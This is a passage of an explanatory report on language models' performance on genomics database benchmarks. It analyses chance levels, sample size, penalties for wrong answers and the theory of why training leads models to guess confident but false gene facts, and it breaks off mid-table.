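SeqQA2, the molecular biology part of LABBench2, is a much larger test of the same ability. It has 20 types of question with 20 versions of each, and programs check the answers, for example by simulating a laboratory reaction with the DNA a model designed. When the sequence was in the prompt, Laurent and colleagues found that every model they tested did worst on questions about specific short pieces of a longer sequence, such as designing primers (short pieces of DNA that start a copying reaction) or identifying amino acids. The models did better on questions about a sequence as a whole, such as how repetitive it is. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of keeping every letter exact, even when the operation itself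 is simple.

The highest SeqQA2 score on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard is 0.442, for Claude Opus 4.6. The leaderboard's summary does not separate runs by whether the model had tools or was given the sequence in the prompt, so this score is only a rough guide to what models do unaided. With neither tools nor the sequence, GPT-5.2 scored 9.5% in Laurent and colleagues' tests and 11.5% in a later rerun.

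Models also did better at scoring an alignment, a task close to BLAST's final step, with both sequences supplied. They can make some sense of two sequences in a prompt, which suggests that they fail GeneTuring's alignment task mainly because they have no genome to compare the single fragment with.

### What models can tell from the letters

GenomeQA asks what kind of DNA a sequence is, without asking for its location. Long and colleagues wrote 5,200 questions with two or four options, using sequences of 6 to 1,000 bases. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Max without worked examples. All but Llama 4 could reason before answering. There are six types of task:

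- Promoters and enhancers: tell the DNA where a cell starts reading a gene from the DNA that boosts this from a distance.
- Splice sites: find the boundaries where cells cut and rejoin RNA copied from the DNA.
- Broad group: say whether a sequence comes from a virus, a prokaryote (here, a bacterium) or a eukaryote (here, a human, mouse or pig).
- Histone marks: predict chemical tags on the proteins that package DNA.
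- Binding sites: find where a protein that controls genes attaches within 100 bases.
- Binding motifs: recognize the 6 to 20 bases that such a protein attaches to.

Long and colleagues also trained three specialized programs for comparison. One used only GC content, the share of bases that are G or C. Another counted three-letter words. The third was DNABERT-2, a model built for DNA, which they trained further on each task. These are the scores on four-option questions, in percent, where random guessing would earn 25:

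| Task | Average of six language models | Gemini 3 Pro | GC content | Three-letter words | DNABERT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters and enhancers | 53.8 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 69.4 | 82.8 |
| Splice sites | 27.7 | 33.4 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 52.8 |
| Broad group | 62.1 | 77.0 | 54.4 | 91.0 | 98.4 |
| Histone marks | 34.7 | 37.8 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 48.2 |
| Binding sites | 47.5 | 59.0 | 41.6 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
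| Binding motifs | 77.7 | 92.0 | 37.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 |

The models clearly drew some information from the sequences. On four-option questions, all six beat chance by a statistically significant margin on every task except splice sites, where two did. With two options, all six beat chance on promoters and enhancers, broad groups, and binding motifs. Five did on binding sites, but only two did on histone marks and one on splice sites. Averaged over the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.3% with two options and 60.9% with four. Long and colleagues ran each test once, so small differences between models may not be repeatable.

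Base composition could explain much of this. Promoters tend to have more G and C than enhancers, and the program that looked only at GC content scored 74.6% on the two-option questions about them, compared with 70.6% for the best language model. On the four-option questions about broad groups, a program that only counted three-letter words scored 91%, 14 points more than Gemini. The language models may therefore have used only some of the information in the composition. The comparison favors the specialized programs, though, because they trained on thousands of labeled examples.

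The splice site task includes a more direct test, for which Long and colleagues made false examples by shuffling real sequences while keeping the frequency of every pair of neighboring letters. Composition therefore gives little help in telling real from shuffled DNA, and most of the models did no better than chance on the task. DNABERT-2 scored 71.8% with two options, so the sequences did contain usable information.

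Long and colleagues also examined 200 of Gemini's errors. In 47% of them the model relied too much on a familiar pattern, and in 32% it relied too much on composition. For example, it classified one virus as a bacterium because of the sequence's high GC content. These explanations are weaker evidence than the scores, because the instructions told every model to consider patterns and GC content. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer.

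In another 13% of the errors, Gemini misquoted the sequence. In one case, it classified an enhancer as a promoter and cited GGGCGG and CCGCCC as evidence, although neither occurs in the 400 bases. The sequence does contain GGGAGCGG, which is similar to GGGCGG. Gemini hallucinated part of the prompt, and more stored knowledge would not have prevented this.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 identified binding sites for CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA into loops, far more often when the question named the protein. Each scored 63.9% on four-option questions that asked for a CTCF binding site, but 27.1% on the same sequences when asked which one helps form loops. Evidently they could often recognize the site but did not connect loops to CTCF and then to its binding pattern. Across the whole benchmark, reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.1's four-option average from 44.0% to 52.3%.

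Binding motifs are the one case that sequence composition does not explain. Gemini answered 92% of the four-option questions correctly, while the best trained program reached 57% and using GC content alone gave 37%. Motifs are short, and scientific papers often print them next to the name of the protein that binds them, so the models have probably memorized many of them.

### Was the genome missing from the training data?

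Shang and colleagues conclude from the models' answers that reference genome data is "not included in their environments". This is surely right if it means that the models had no genome to consult while answering, but the test does not show that the genome was absent from their training data.

A standard genome file names a chromosome on one line and then lists all its bases. Chromosome 8 has about 145 million bases, or about 56 million tokens at the rate estimated above. Developers train models on much shorter pieces of text, so almost every piece of the file would contain bases and no chromosome name. A model could memorize all the pieces and still be unable to identify which chromosome a fragment came from. The wrong Ensembl identifiers that belonged to other genes may have a similar cause.

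Asking the model to continue a sequence would be a better test. A tester could supply 100 bases from a part of the genome that occurs only once and ask for the next 20. Random guessing would get all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts, so even a few successes would show that the model had memorized some of the genome. Consistent failure would suggest that it had not, but would not prove that the genome was missing from the training data, since models do not memorize everything they train on.

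### Could a model store the genome?

A model might also fail because the genome is too large to store in its weights. With four possible bases, each takes 2 bits, so 3.1 billion bases take about 775 megabytes. Repeats would allow some compression, so this estimate is slightly too high.

Researchers estimate how much a model can store by training it on random data, which has no general patterns and can only be memorized. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits, from 96 training runs with random labels. The estimates differ more than fourfold,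 but they all lead to the same conclusion for large models.

For comparison, *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, an issue of a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

| Bits stored per parameter | Parameters needed for the genome | Share of Kimi K3's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 1.7 billion | 0.06% |
| 2 | 3.1 billion | 0.11% |
| 0.8 | 7.8 billion | 0.28% |

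Kimi K3 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the largest model Morris and colleagues trained, so applying these rates to it is a big extrapolation. But even if the lowest rate were 100 times too high for Kimi K3, the genome would take up only 28% of its capacity. Naming chromosomes should take less capacity than reciting the whole genome, since a model would only have to recognize a landmark or two in each stretch of 100 bases.

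Limited capacity is an obstacle for small models. BioGPT, with about 350 million parameters, could store roughly a fifth of the genome at the highest rate, and only if it stored nothing else. Capacity is unlikely to be the main problem for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, although their developers have not published their sizes.

Even a large model has no spare capacity for the genome, because it trains on far more text than it can store word for word. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until they reach capacity and then memorize less of each example as they start to learn general patterns. The genome would have to compete with everything else in the training data, and repetition would matter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

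Exposure, meaning how often something appeared in the training text, is therefore the more likely limit for large models. This is an inference, because the developers of the commercial models that Shang and colleagues tested do not disclose their training data. But the genome is mostly stored in large compressed files that a program collecting web pages would probably skip, and filters that select for readable text would tend to remove long runs of A, C, G and T. One full copy is about 1.2 billion tokens, a tiny part of the trillions that large models train on, so developers could include it many times if they had a reason to. To teach alignment, they would also need to put the chromosome's name next to the fragments. Scientific papers already label binding motifs in a similar way, which is probably why Gemini 3 Pro recognizes them so well.

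## What a low score shows

A score of 5% means very different things on different database questions, because some answers are much easier to guess than others. Interpreting a low score therefore starts with working out the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. The next things to check are the number of questions, how refusals are counted and how reliable the answer key is.

### What guessing would earn

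The chance level depends on how the researchers chose their questions. For GeneTuring's alignment task, Shang and colleagues picked one of 24 chromosomes with equal probability, then a position on it. Any guess therefore had a 1 in 24 chance (4.2%) of being right, whether a model always named chromosome 1 or varied its answer.

The SNP location task uses randomly chosen SNPs, and longer chromosomes have more of them. Chromosome 1 makes up about 8% of the genome, so a model that always answered "chromosome 1" would score about 8%, assuming SNPs are about equally common everywhere. A model that named all 24 chromosomes equally often would still score 4.2%. On gene location, always answering "chromosome 1" would score 9% or 10%, because that chromosome has about that share of human genes.

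The species task draws on seven species with equal probability, so always answering "human" would score 1 in 7, or 14.3%. The prompt does not list the seven, and a model that guessed other organisms would do worse. All seven are eukaryotes, so if the graders applied the half-point rule for broader answers literally, a model that always answered "a eukaryote" would score 50% without looking at the DNA. Always answering "a mammal" would score 21%.

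Random guessing would get about half of the protein-coding questions right, and always giving the more common answer could do better. About 43% of officially named human genes code for proteins, so in a sample with that mix, always answering "no" would score 57%. That score could be higher in practice, because NCBI's catalogue also has many genes without official names, few of which code for proteins.

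A model that converted Ensembl identifiers to gene symbols by naming random protein-coding genes would be right about once in 19,294 attempts, or 0.005% of the time.

### How much 50 questions can show

The 2023 scores that Jin and colleagues list come from 50 questions per task, so luck matters a lot. If a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, the chance that it gets exactly k of n questions right follows the binomial distribution:

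P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A model that guesses chromosomes at random has a p of 1/24. Over 50 questions, it would get about two right on average, and between zero and five right 98% of the time. A score from 0 to 0.10 is therefore consistent with random guessing.

The same mathematics, used in reverse, gives the range of underlying success rates that fit a score. The table gives 95% ranges for some of the 2023 scores, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small samples.

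| Model and task | Score | Success rates that fit | What guessing would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, SNP location | 0.05 | 2% to 15% | 4% to 8% |
| BioMedLM, gene location | 0.12 | 6% to 24% | 4% to 10% |
| GPT-3, species | 0.20 | 11% to 33% | 14% |
| GPT-3, protein-coding genes | 0.70 | 56% to 81% | 50% to 57%, or more |
| Each of the five models, Ensembl conversion | 0.00 | 0% to 7% | 0.005% |

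Guessing could easily produce the first three scores, so they are not evidence of stored knowledge. GPT-3's score of 0.70 is clearly better than coin flipping, which would get 35 or more out of 50 right only about 0.3% of the time, but it is not clearly better than always answering "no".

A model that knew 7% of the Ensembl identifiers, or those of about 1,400 protein-coding genes, could still miss all 50 conversion questions by bad luck. The zeros therefore mean that no model had memorized enough of the catalogue to be useful, but a model could still have memorized the identifiers of several hundred well-known genes. A single correct answer would have been good evidence of memorization, because a model that guessed would get one in only about 1 of every 390 50-question tests.

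High scores also need to be compared with chance. Another GeneTuring task asks whether a protein that controls genes switches a particular gene on or off. Abdelsalam and colleagues report that SeqSnap, a version of GPT-4o that Shang and colleagues connected to NCBI's databases, scored 58%. On 100 questions, coin flipping usually scores between 40% and 60%.

### Why repeated answers add less than they seem to

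ChatGPT's score of 0.05 on SNP location amounts to 2.5 correct answers out of 50, which is impossible if each question gets one answer worth 0 or 1. The score probably averages several answers to each question.

In the 2025 version, each model answers every question three times, for a total of 300 answers per task. Answers to the same question are not independent, because a model that has memorized a gene's chromosome will probably get it right all three times, and one that hasn't may repeat the same wrong guess. If all three answers always agreed, the 300 answers would give no better an estimate of the model's success rate than 100 answers, one per question.

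Statisticians allow for the correlation between repeated answers to the same question by dividing the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between them. With three answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, 300 answers are worth about 150 independent ones. For a score of 5%, treating all 300 as independent gives a range of 3% to 8%, while counting only the 100 questions gives 2% to 11%. Finding out how many records a model has stored would take more questions, because repeating the same ones only shows how consistent it is.

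BioGPT and BioMedLM need separate treatment because the researchers asked them each question once and recorded their top three answers. If those answers name three different chromosomes, at most one can be right, so the average score over all three could not exceed one third.

### Different ways to score zero

A model can score zero by giving wrong answers, by declining to answer or by misunderstanding the questions. Comparing the score with chance sometimes helps to tell these apart. In 2023, GPT-3 scored 0.20 on the species task and ChatGPT scored 0.00. A model that named one of the seven species at random would miss all 50 questions about once in 2,200 tests. ChatGPT was therefore almost certainly doing something else, such as declining to answer or naming organisms outside the seven. GPT-3 may have scored higher only because it guessed from a more suitable list.

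Shang and colleagues used four measures to separate the possibilities:

- **Comprehension:** the share of all questions that the model understood, judging by whether it gave a relevant response.
- **Hallucination:** among the questions it understood, the share of answers that scored 0.
- **Incapacity awareness:** among the questions it understood, the share where it admitted that it could not answer.
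- **Accuracy:** among all questions, the share of answers that scored 1 or 0.5.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, while the hallucination rate is the share it gets wrong among only the questions it understood. If a model misunderstands 40 of 100 questions, declines 30, gets 27 wrong and gets 3 right, its accuracy is 3% but its hallucination rate is 45%, or 27 of 60. Misunderstood questions also lower the accuracy of systems that do well. One version of GeneGPT, the database-calling system that Jin and colleagues built, had 70% accuracy at extracting DNA sequences. It understood only 74% of the questions, so it got about 95% of those right.

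Partial credit can also change what a score means. The accuracy measure counts a half-point answer as a success, so the model that always answered "a eukaryote" could have 100% accuracy on the species task and no hallucinations. In the coding tasks, a program earns half a point if it runs and queries a relevant database, even if its answer is wrong.

Shang and colleagues use two rules to score questions that can have several answers. For gene aliases, they use the Jaccard index, which is the number of symbols in both the model's answer and the key divided by the number in either. If the key has one symbol and the model lists four, including the right one, it scores 1/4. For gene–disease association, the score is the share of the correct genes that the model lists, so extra names don't lower it. A model could raise its score by listing every gene it associates with similar diseases, which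 is a reason for caution about GPT-3's 0.34 and ChatGPT's 0.31 on that task.

### Taking points off for wrong answers

Measured by accuracy alone, a refusal is as bad as a false identifier. For their overall score, Shang and colleagues change the score for each completely wrong answer from 0 to −1. Refusing to answer or misunderstanding the question scores 0.

This scoring rule makes a big difference on Ensembl conversion. GPT-4o's 99% error rate without web access puts its overall score on the task close to −1. A model that declined every question would score 0, although both would have an accuracy of about zero. The rule is less sensible for misunderstandings, because a model that replied with irrelevant text would also score 0 and rank above GPT-4o.

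The penalty also changes when it makes sense for a model to answer. Suppose its best answer has probability p of being right, and declining earns 0. Without the penalty, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so answering earns p on average. Even a wild guess at an Ensembl identifier is then worth making if p is above zero.

If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the average from answering is:

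p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Guessing gains points on average only if p, the probability of being right, is more than 1/2. A random guess at a chromosome would lose about 0.92 points on average, so a model would do better to decline. But on the protein-coding questions, always answering "no" would gain about 0.13 points per question if 57% of the genes are noncoding. A penalty of 1 therefore discourages guessing when there are many possible answers, but not when one of two answers is more common.

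Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a way to set the penalty for any level of confidence. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average from answering is p − L(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty has to be:

L = t/(1 − t)

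| Confidence needed before answering pays | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The researchers' 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but this is a slip, since 0.75/0.25 is 3.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong chromosome in a quiz does little harm, while a wrong identifier in a data file could lead a laboratory to study the wrong gene. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend stating the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. GeneTuring's questions do not mention a penalty, so the overall score reflects both a model's knowledge and how readily it guesses when no penalty is stated.

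### How two models can swap places

Kalai and colleagues also give a real example of a ranking that depends on the penalty. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The prompts included no scoring rule for wrong answers. The scores below are points per 100 questions, calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that always declines |
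|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 0% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Score if errors cost 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Score if errors cost 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Score if errors cost 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers, so even a small penalty for errors reverses their order. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, the two models tie when 16.0 − 20.8L = 20.6 − 76.8L, or when L is about 0.08. GPT-5-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. With a penalty of 1, declining every question, which scores 0, beats both models.

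GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy did not mean it was less able to answer the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty and to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100 than before but got only about 6 more right, so declining had mostly avoided wrong answers.

A biological benchmark could produce the same reversal. If one model declines most Ensembl questions and another always gives an identifier, the second may get a few more right because some answers based on partial recall of a pairing will be correct. Ranking the models by accuracy would then favor the one that gives users far more false identifiers.

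### When the answer key is at fault

A correct answer can also score zero because of a problem with the answer key. GeneTuring's 2023 alignment questions did not specify a reference genome, so Jin and colleagues gave half a point for the right chromosome with the wrong position. GeneGPT made 49 errors on the 50 questions, and Jin and colleagues put 42 of them in a category made up mostly of these half-point answers. If all 42 earned half a point, GeneGPT named the right chromosome 43 times, which matches its reported score of 0.44. In the 2025 version, which scores only the chromosome, a later version of GeneGPT got 91%.

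A low score on the gene location task is also partly a result of including genes that even a major database does not list. GeneTuring took its genes for this task from the GENCODE catalogue, which includes provisional entries such as AC093802.1. For 17 of the 50 questions, GeneGPT made the correct request to NCBI's databases, but the records it got back did not contain the answer. The answer key may still be right for these genes, but few people will have written about them.

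Aliases are a problem because different genes can share them. Shang and colleagues left out genes with several locations and SNPs associated with more than one gene, but they describe no similar check for aliases. The benchmark includes the gene SLC38A6, whose aliases are SNAT6 and NAT-1. The question uses SNAT6, which is fairly clear, but the alias was chosen at random. If it had been NAT-1, a model could reasonably have answered NAT1, the official symbol of a different gene, and scored zero.

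Records also go out of date. An answer key written before C9orf64 was renamed QNG1 would mark QNG1 wrong, and a model trained mainly on older text might answer C9orf64 when the key has QNG1. Questions about which chromosome a gene is on are less affected, because a new reference genome rarely moves a gene to a different chromosome.

Automatic scoring introduces its own errors. Abdelsalam and colleagues' exact matching counted *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* as wrong when the answer key had "yeast". Their database-connected system, GeneGenie, had a median score of only 8% on the protein-coding questions across six models. Coin flipping would score about 50%, so ignorance cannot explain this result. Abdelsalam and colleagues attribute it to ambiguous database records and poor prompts. The key's format may also be a cause. Jin and colleagues had to convert "yes" and "no" to "TRUE" and "NA" before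 comparing answers with the 2023 key. If the newer key has the same format, exact matching would mark every plain "yes" or "no" wrong.

Scoring a system with database access is one way to check an answer key. In 2023, GeneGPT scored 100% on Ensembl conversion and gene–SNP association, and at least 98% on SNP location. The keys for those tasks must therefore agree almost perfectly with NCBI's records, so faults in the keys cannot explain why models without tools scored near zero.

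A public answer key can also inflate scores. Shang and colleagues put all 1,600 questions and answers on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, where developers may collect them as training text. A model could then memorize the answer to a test question without learning anything about other genes. The same files include the tested models' responses, many of them wrong, so a later model could also learn wrong answers.

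There is little sign that models have memorized the answer key on a large scale. Exact matching should favor a model that had, since it would tend to reproduce the key's wording. Even the best model that Abdelsalam and colleagues tested without tools matched only 15.8% of the key. But some of the questions may have appeared too late to be in these models' training data, so newer models could have an advantage.

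Researchers could easily test whether a model's training data included the answer key, because GeneTuring's questions follow fixed templates. A researcher could pick 100 new genes at random from the same files, ask the same questions about them and compare the scores. If the model did much better on the published genes than on the new ones, its training data probably included the key.

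## Why training produces confident guesses

Language models often give a specific answer to an unfamiliar database question instead of "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues offer two reasons why. Learning to predict text leads a model to guess at facts it has not learned, and the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. A theorem supports the first reason, while the second is an argument about incentives with weaker evidence.

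### What pretraining rewards

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use example answers, human ratings and automatic checks to turn the resulting base model into an assistant.

Suppose a line in the pretraining text gives a gene symbol followed by its Ensembl identifier. A model can learn the prefix ENSG00000 from other genes' records, but it cannot work out the last six digits from them. If it has not stored this gene's identifier, it can only spread its probability over the possible numbers, perhaps favoring those it has seen most often.

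Predicting "I don't know" would make the model worse at this task. Pretraining minimizes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Putting half of its probability on "I don't know" would halve the probability of the correct identifier and add one bit to the model's loss on every such line. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make a similar point about ordinary prose in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. An ending like "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely if the training text has no such retractions.

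A model's probabilities can be accurate even when its answer is wrong. If nothing in its training favors any of a million identifiers, a probability of one in a million for each is accurate. But the program running the model still picks one, and the identifier it outputs doesn't show how low that probability was.

### Writing true statements and recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by comparing generating true statements with recognizing them. They call the recognition task the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a classifier labels each statement valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the theorem assumes is free of errors. The other half are false but plausible statements, chosen at random with equal probability.

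Any base model can serve as the classifier. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the rule is to label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem says:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model generates a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid statements that it labels wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements among the plausible ones.
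- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

The proof treats the classifier's two possible mistakes separately. One is labeling a false statement valid. Each false statement appears in the Is-It-Valid problem with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model gives any that the classifier mislabels a probability above 1/|E|. So the model generates these statements at least twice as often as they cause labeling mistakes.

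The other mistake is to label a true statement invalid because the model gives it a probability at or below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 20% of the training distribution. They cause mistakes in 10% of Is-It-Valid cases, since only half of the cases come from that distribution. The total probability the model gives to statements at or below the threshold must be within δ of 20%. True statements can account for very little of that, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 20% must therefore go to false statements, again twice the rate of labeling mistakes. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

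The bound is useful only if δ, the model's calibration error, is small. A forecaster is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen. If the statements above the threshold make up 50% of the text but the model gives them 60%, scaling their probabilities down would reduce the loss. Pretraining should therefore remove most of the gap if the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. Kalai and colleagues also point to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. As Kalai and Vempala note, choosing among four options is a different test from generating statements, so this is only indirect support.

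### The share of facts seen once

For arbitrary facts, the theorem implies that a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala proved the original version, for text generated without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and to training text that includes some "I don't know" responses.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The training text contains 100,000 statements that each pair a human protein-coding gene with its Ensembl identifier, distributed as follows:

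| How often the pairing appears | Genes | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| More than once | 5,000 | 90,000 |
| Once | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Never | 4,294 | 0 |

Statements that appear once make up 10% of the total. This share estimates how often the next statement from the same source would be about a gene that the text has not covered. If we remove one of the 100,000 statements at random, its gene will be missing from the rest only if that statement appeared once, which happens 10% of the time. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

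If users ask about each gene in proportion to how often it appears in the source, about 10% of the questions will concern the 4,294 genes missing from the model's training text. If that text never includes "I don't know", a calibrated model will answer these questions too. Each gene has a million possible numbers, so almost all of these answers will be wrong, and the model's overall error rate will be about 10%.

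The Is-It-Valid bound gives the same result. For an unseen gene, the model gives each identifier a probability of one in a million, just below the threshold of 1 in 999,999. It therefore labels every identifier invalid and is wrong on the half of the cases that are true. A 50% mistake rate on a tenth of the questions makes err_iiv 5%, which the bound doubles to 10%. The |V|/|E| term hardly matters, because each question has two valid replies (the right identifier and "I don't know") and 999,999 wrong ones.

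The model's errors here are on genes it never saw. The pairings it saw once are used only to estimate how common such genes are. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that remembers every pairing, including those it saw once, and still has an error rate close to this estimate. A real model with an imperfect memory would do worse.

The 2025 theorem guarantees nothing for an example this small, because it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N to allow for chance, where N is the number of statements. For 100,000 statements, this is 33 percentage points, more than the whole 10%. For 100 million, it would be about 1.5 points. Kalai and Vempala's theorem subtracts only about 2 points for chance in this example, so if its assumptions hold, it would still guarantee an error rate of nearly 8% for statements generated without a prompt.

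### Why the result does not predict a benchmark score

The theorem averages over the training distribution, in which famous genes appear often. GeneTuring draws its genes at random, so an obscure gene is as likely to appear as TP53. In the example, a model that remembered every pairing it had seen would still get 22% of randomly drawn genes wrong (4,294 of 19,294). If it forgot the pairings it saw only once, it would get 74% wrong. A model trained on this text could therefore have an error rate of 10% on one set of questions and a much higher one on another.

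GPT-4o's 99% error rate on Ensembl conversion probably needs a further explanation. Either its training text lacked nearly all of the pairings, or it contained many that the model did not store. Gene tables are common in public data files, so the model probably failed to store some pairings that were in its training text. The facts-seen-once result does not cover these failures. Kalai and Vempala write that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear more than once in its training text.

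Kalai and colleagues discuss the same problem for references to books and articles. Most references appear in several places, such as journal pages, citation lists and authors' websites, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet models are known for inventing them. The researchers suggest that the cause may be that models represent this kind of information badly, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database filled from the same text. Kalai and Vempala also mention limited model capacity. Gene identifiers, like references, are exact strings that a model must reproduce perfectly, so the same explanation may apply.

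The bound is also weaker when there are fewer possible wrong answers. For a chromosome question with 23 wrong answers, the |V|/|E| term is 2/23, or about 9 percentage points, which would cancel most of the 10% in the example. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a gene codes for a protein, has only one wrong answer, so the term equals 2 and the bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, but it depends on how well the best possible model of a given type could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

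The facts-seen-once result also does not explain failures at calculation. Translating a gene into a protein follows rules, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that a model could work out from rules. The general bound still applies to such tasks, but it only links two kinds of error and does not explain why a model makes either. In Kalai and colleagues' counting example, DeepSeek-V3 failed, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out DEEPSEEK and counted its Ds correctly. This suggests that V3's error came from its method rather than its store of facts.

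Kalai and colleagues also list computational difficulty as a cause of error, giving the example of decrypting a message without the key. Sequence alignment is easy by comparison, since BLAST does it quickly on an ordinary computer. A model without tools fails at it because it has no genome to search.

### Whether calibration is the real cause

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. If all the training data is true, every false statement must be new, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate. Conversely, a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, assuming that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible statements and that the training data gives no reason to think one unseen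 statement more likely to be true than another.

This better describes the problem with identifiers. If an uncalibrated model still writes new gene–identifier pairs, nearly all of them will be wrong. It can avoid all errors by writing only pairs it has seen, but then it must decline whenever it has not seen the gene. Das and Srivastava also show that a larger training set does not eliminate hallucination as long as the model keeps innovating. Kalai and Vempala's simplest assumptions had left open the possibility that it might.

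The assumption about unseen statements fits Ensembl numbers, which follow no pattern that would identify the gene, but it does not fit gene symbols. A model can infer the mouse symbol Creb1 from the human symbol CREB1 without having seen the pair. When a rule like this connects the question to the answer, a model can produce new statements that are mostly true.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination relates to miscalibration and to the share of facts seen once. The size of each effect varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they draw only qualitative conclusions. Kalai and colleagues write that this work largely supports their theory. But because the effects vary so much, the formula can't reliably predict a model's actual error rate from the share of facts seen once.

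In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector given a growing list of true statements can determine if a language model ever produces false ones. They prove that this is impossible for most collections of possible "worlds", but always possible if the detector is also given false statements labeled as false. Pretraining resembles the case with only true statements, since a table of genes and identifiers contains no wrong pairs marked as wrong.

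The impossibility result does not carry over directly to databases, though, because it depends on collections that include infinitely large sets of true statements. Ensembl has a finite number of records, and a detector that had stored all of them could check any pairing. A model that has learned that each gene has one Ensembl identifier can also rule out every other identifier for the genes it has stored. For other genes, it would need to detect that it has no record. Developers can train it to do this by providing feedback on wrong answers in post-training.

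### Later training can teach a model to decline

The theorem applies to base models, but nearly everyone uses models that have been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that uses a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Their summary on OpenAI's website lists "hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain.

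On biology questions, post-trained models have differed widely in how often they guess when they have no information. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of microbial species, with a prompt that allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. The models assigned an invented species to a group 34% of the time overall, with rates of 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. An invented name may be easier to reject than a real but obscure gene, and the prompt made declining easy, but the result shows that not every language model must guess when it has no information.

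### Whether tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that many models that could learn to decline still guess because developers select and tune them using benchmarks that give no credit for declining. Under such scoring, a guess is worthwhile even if it has only a tiny chance of being right. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including the software test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance could get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with some hallucinations 5 or 6.

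In their 2026 paper, they also tested how a simple way of reducing hallucinations would fare under accuracy scoring. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined to answer. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention how answers would be scored. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

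| Model | Right, normal | Right, with check | Wrong, normal | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
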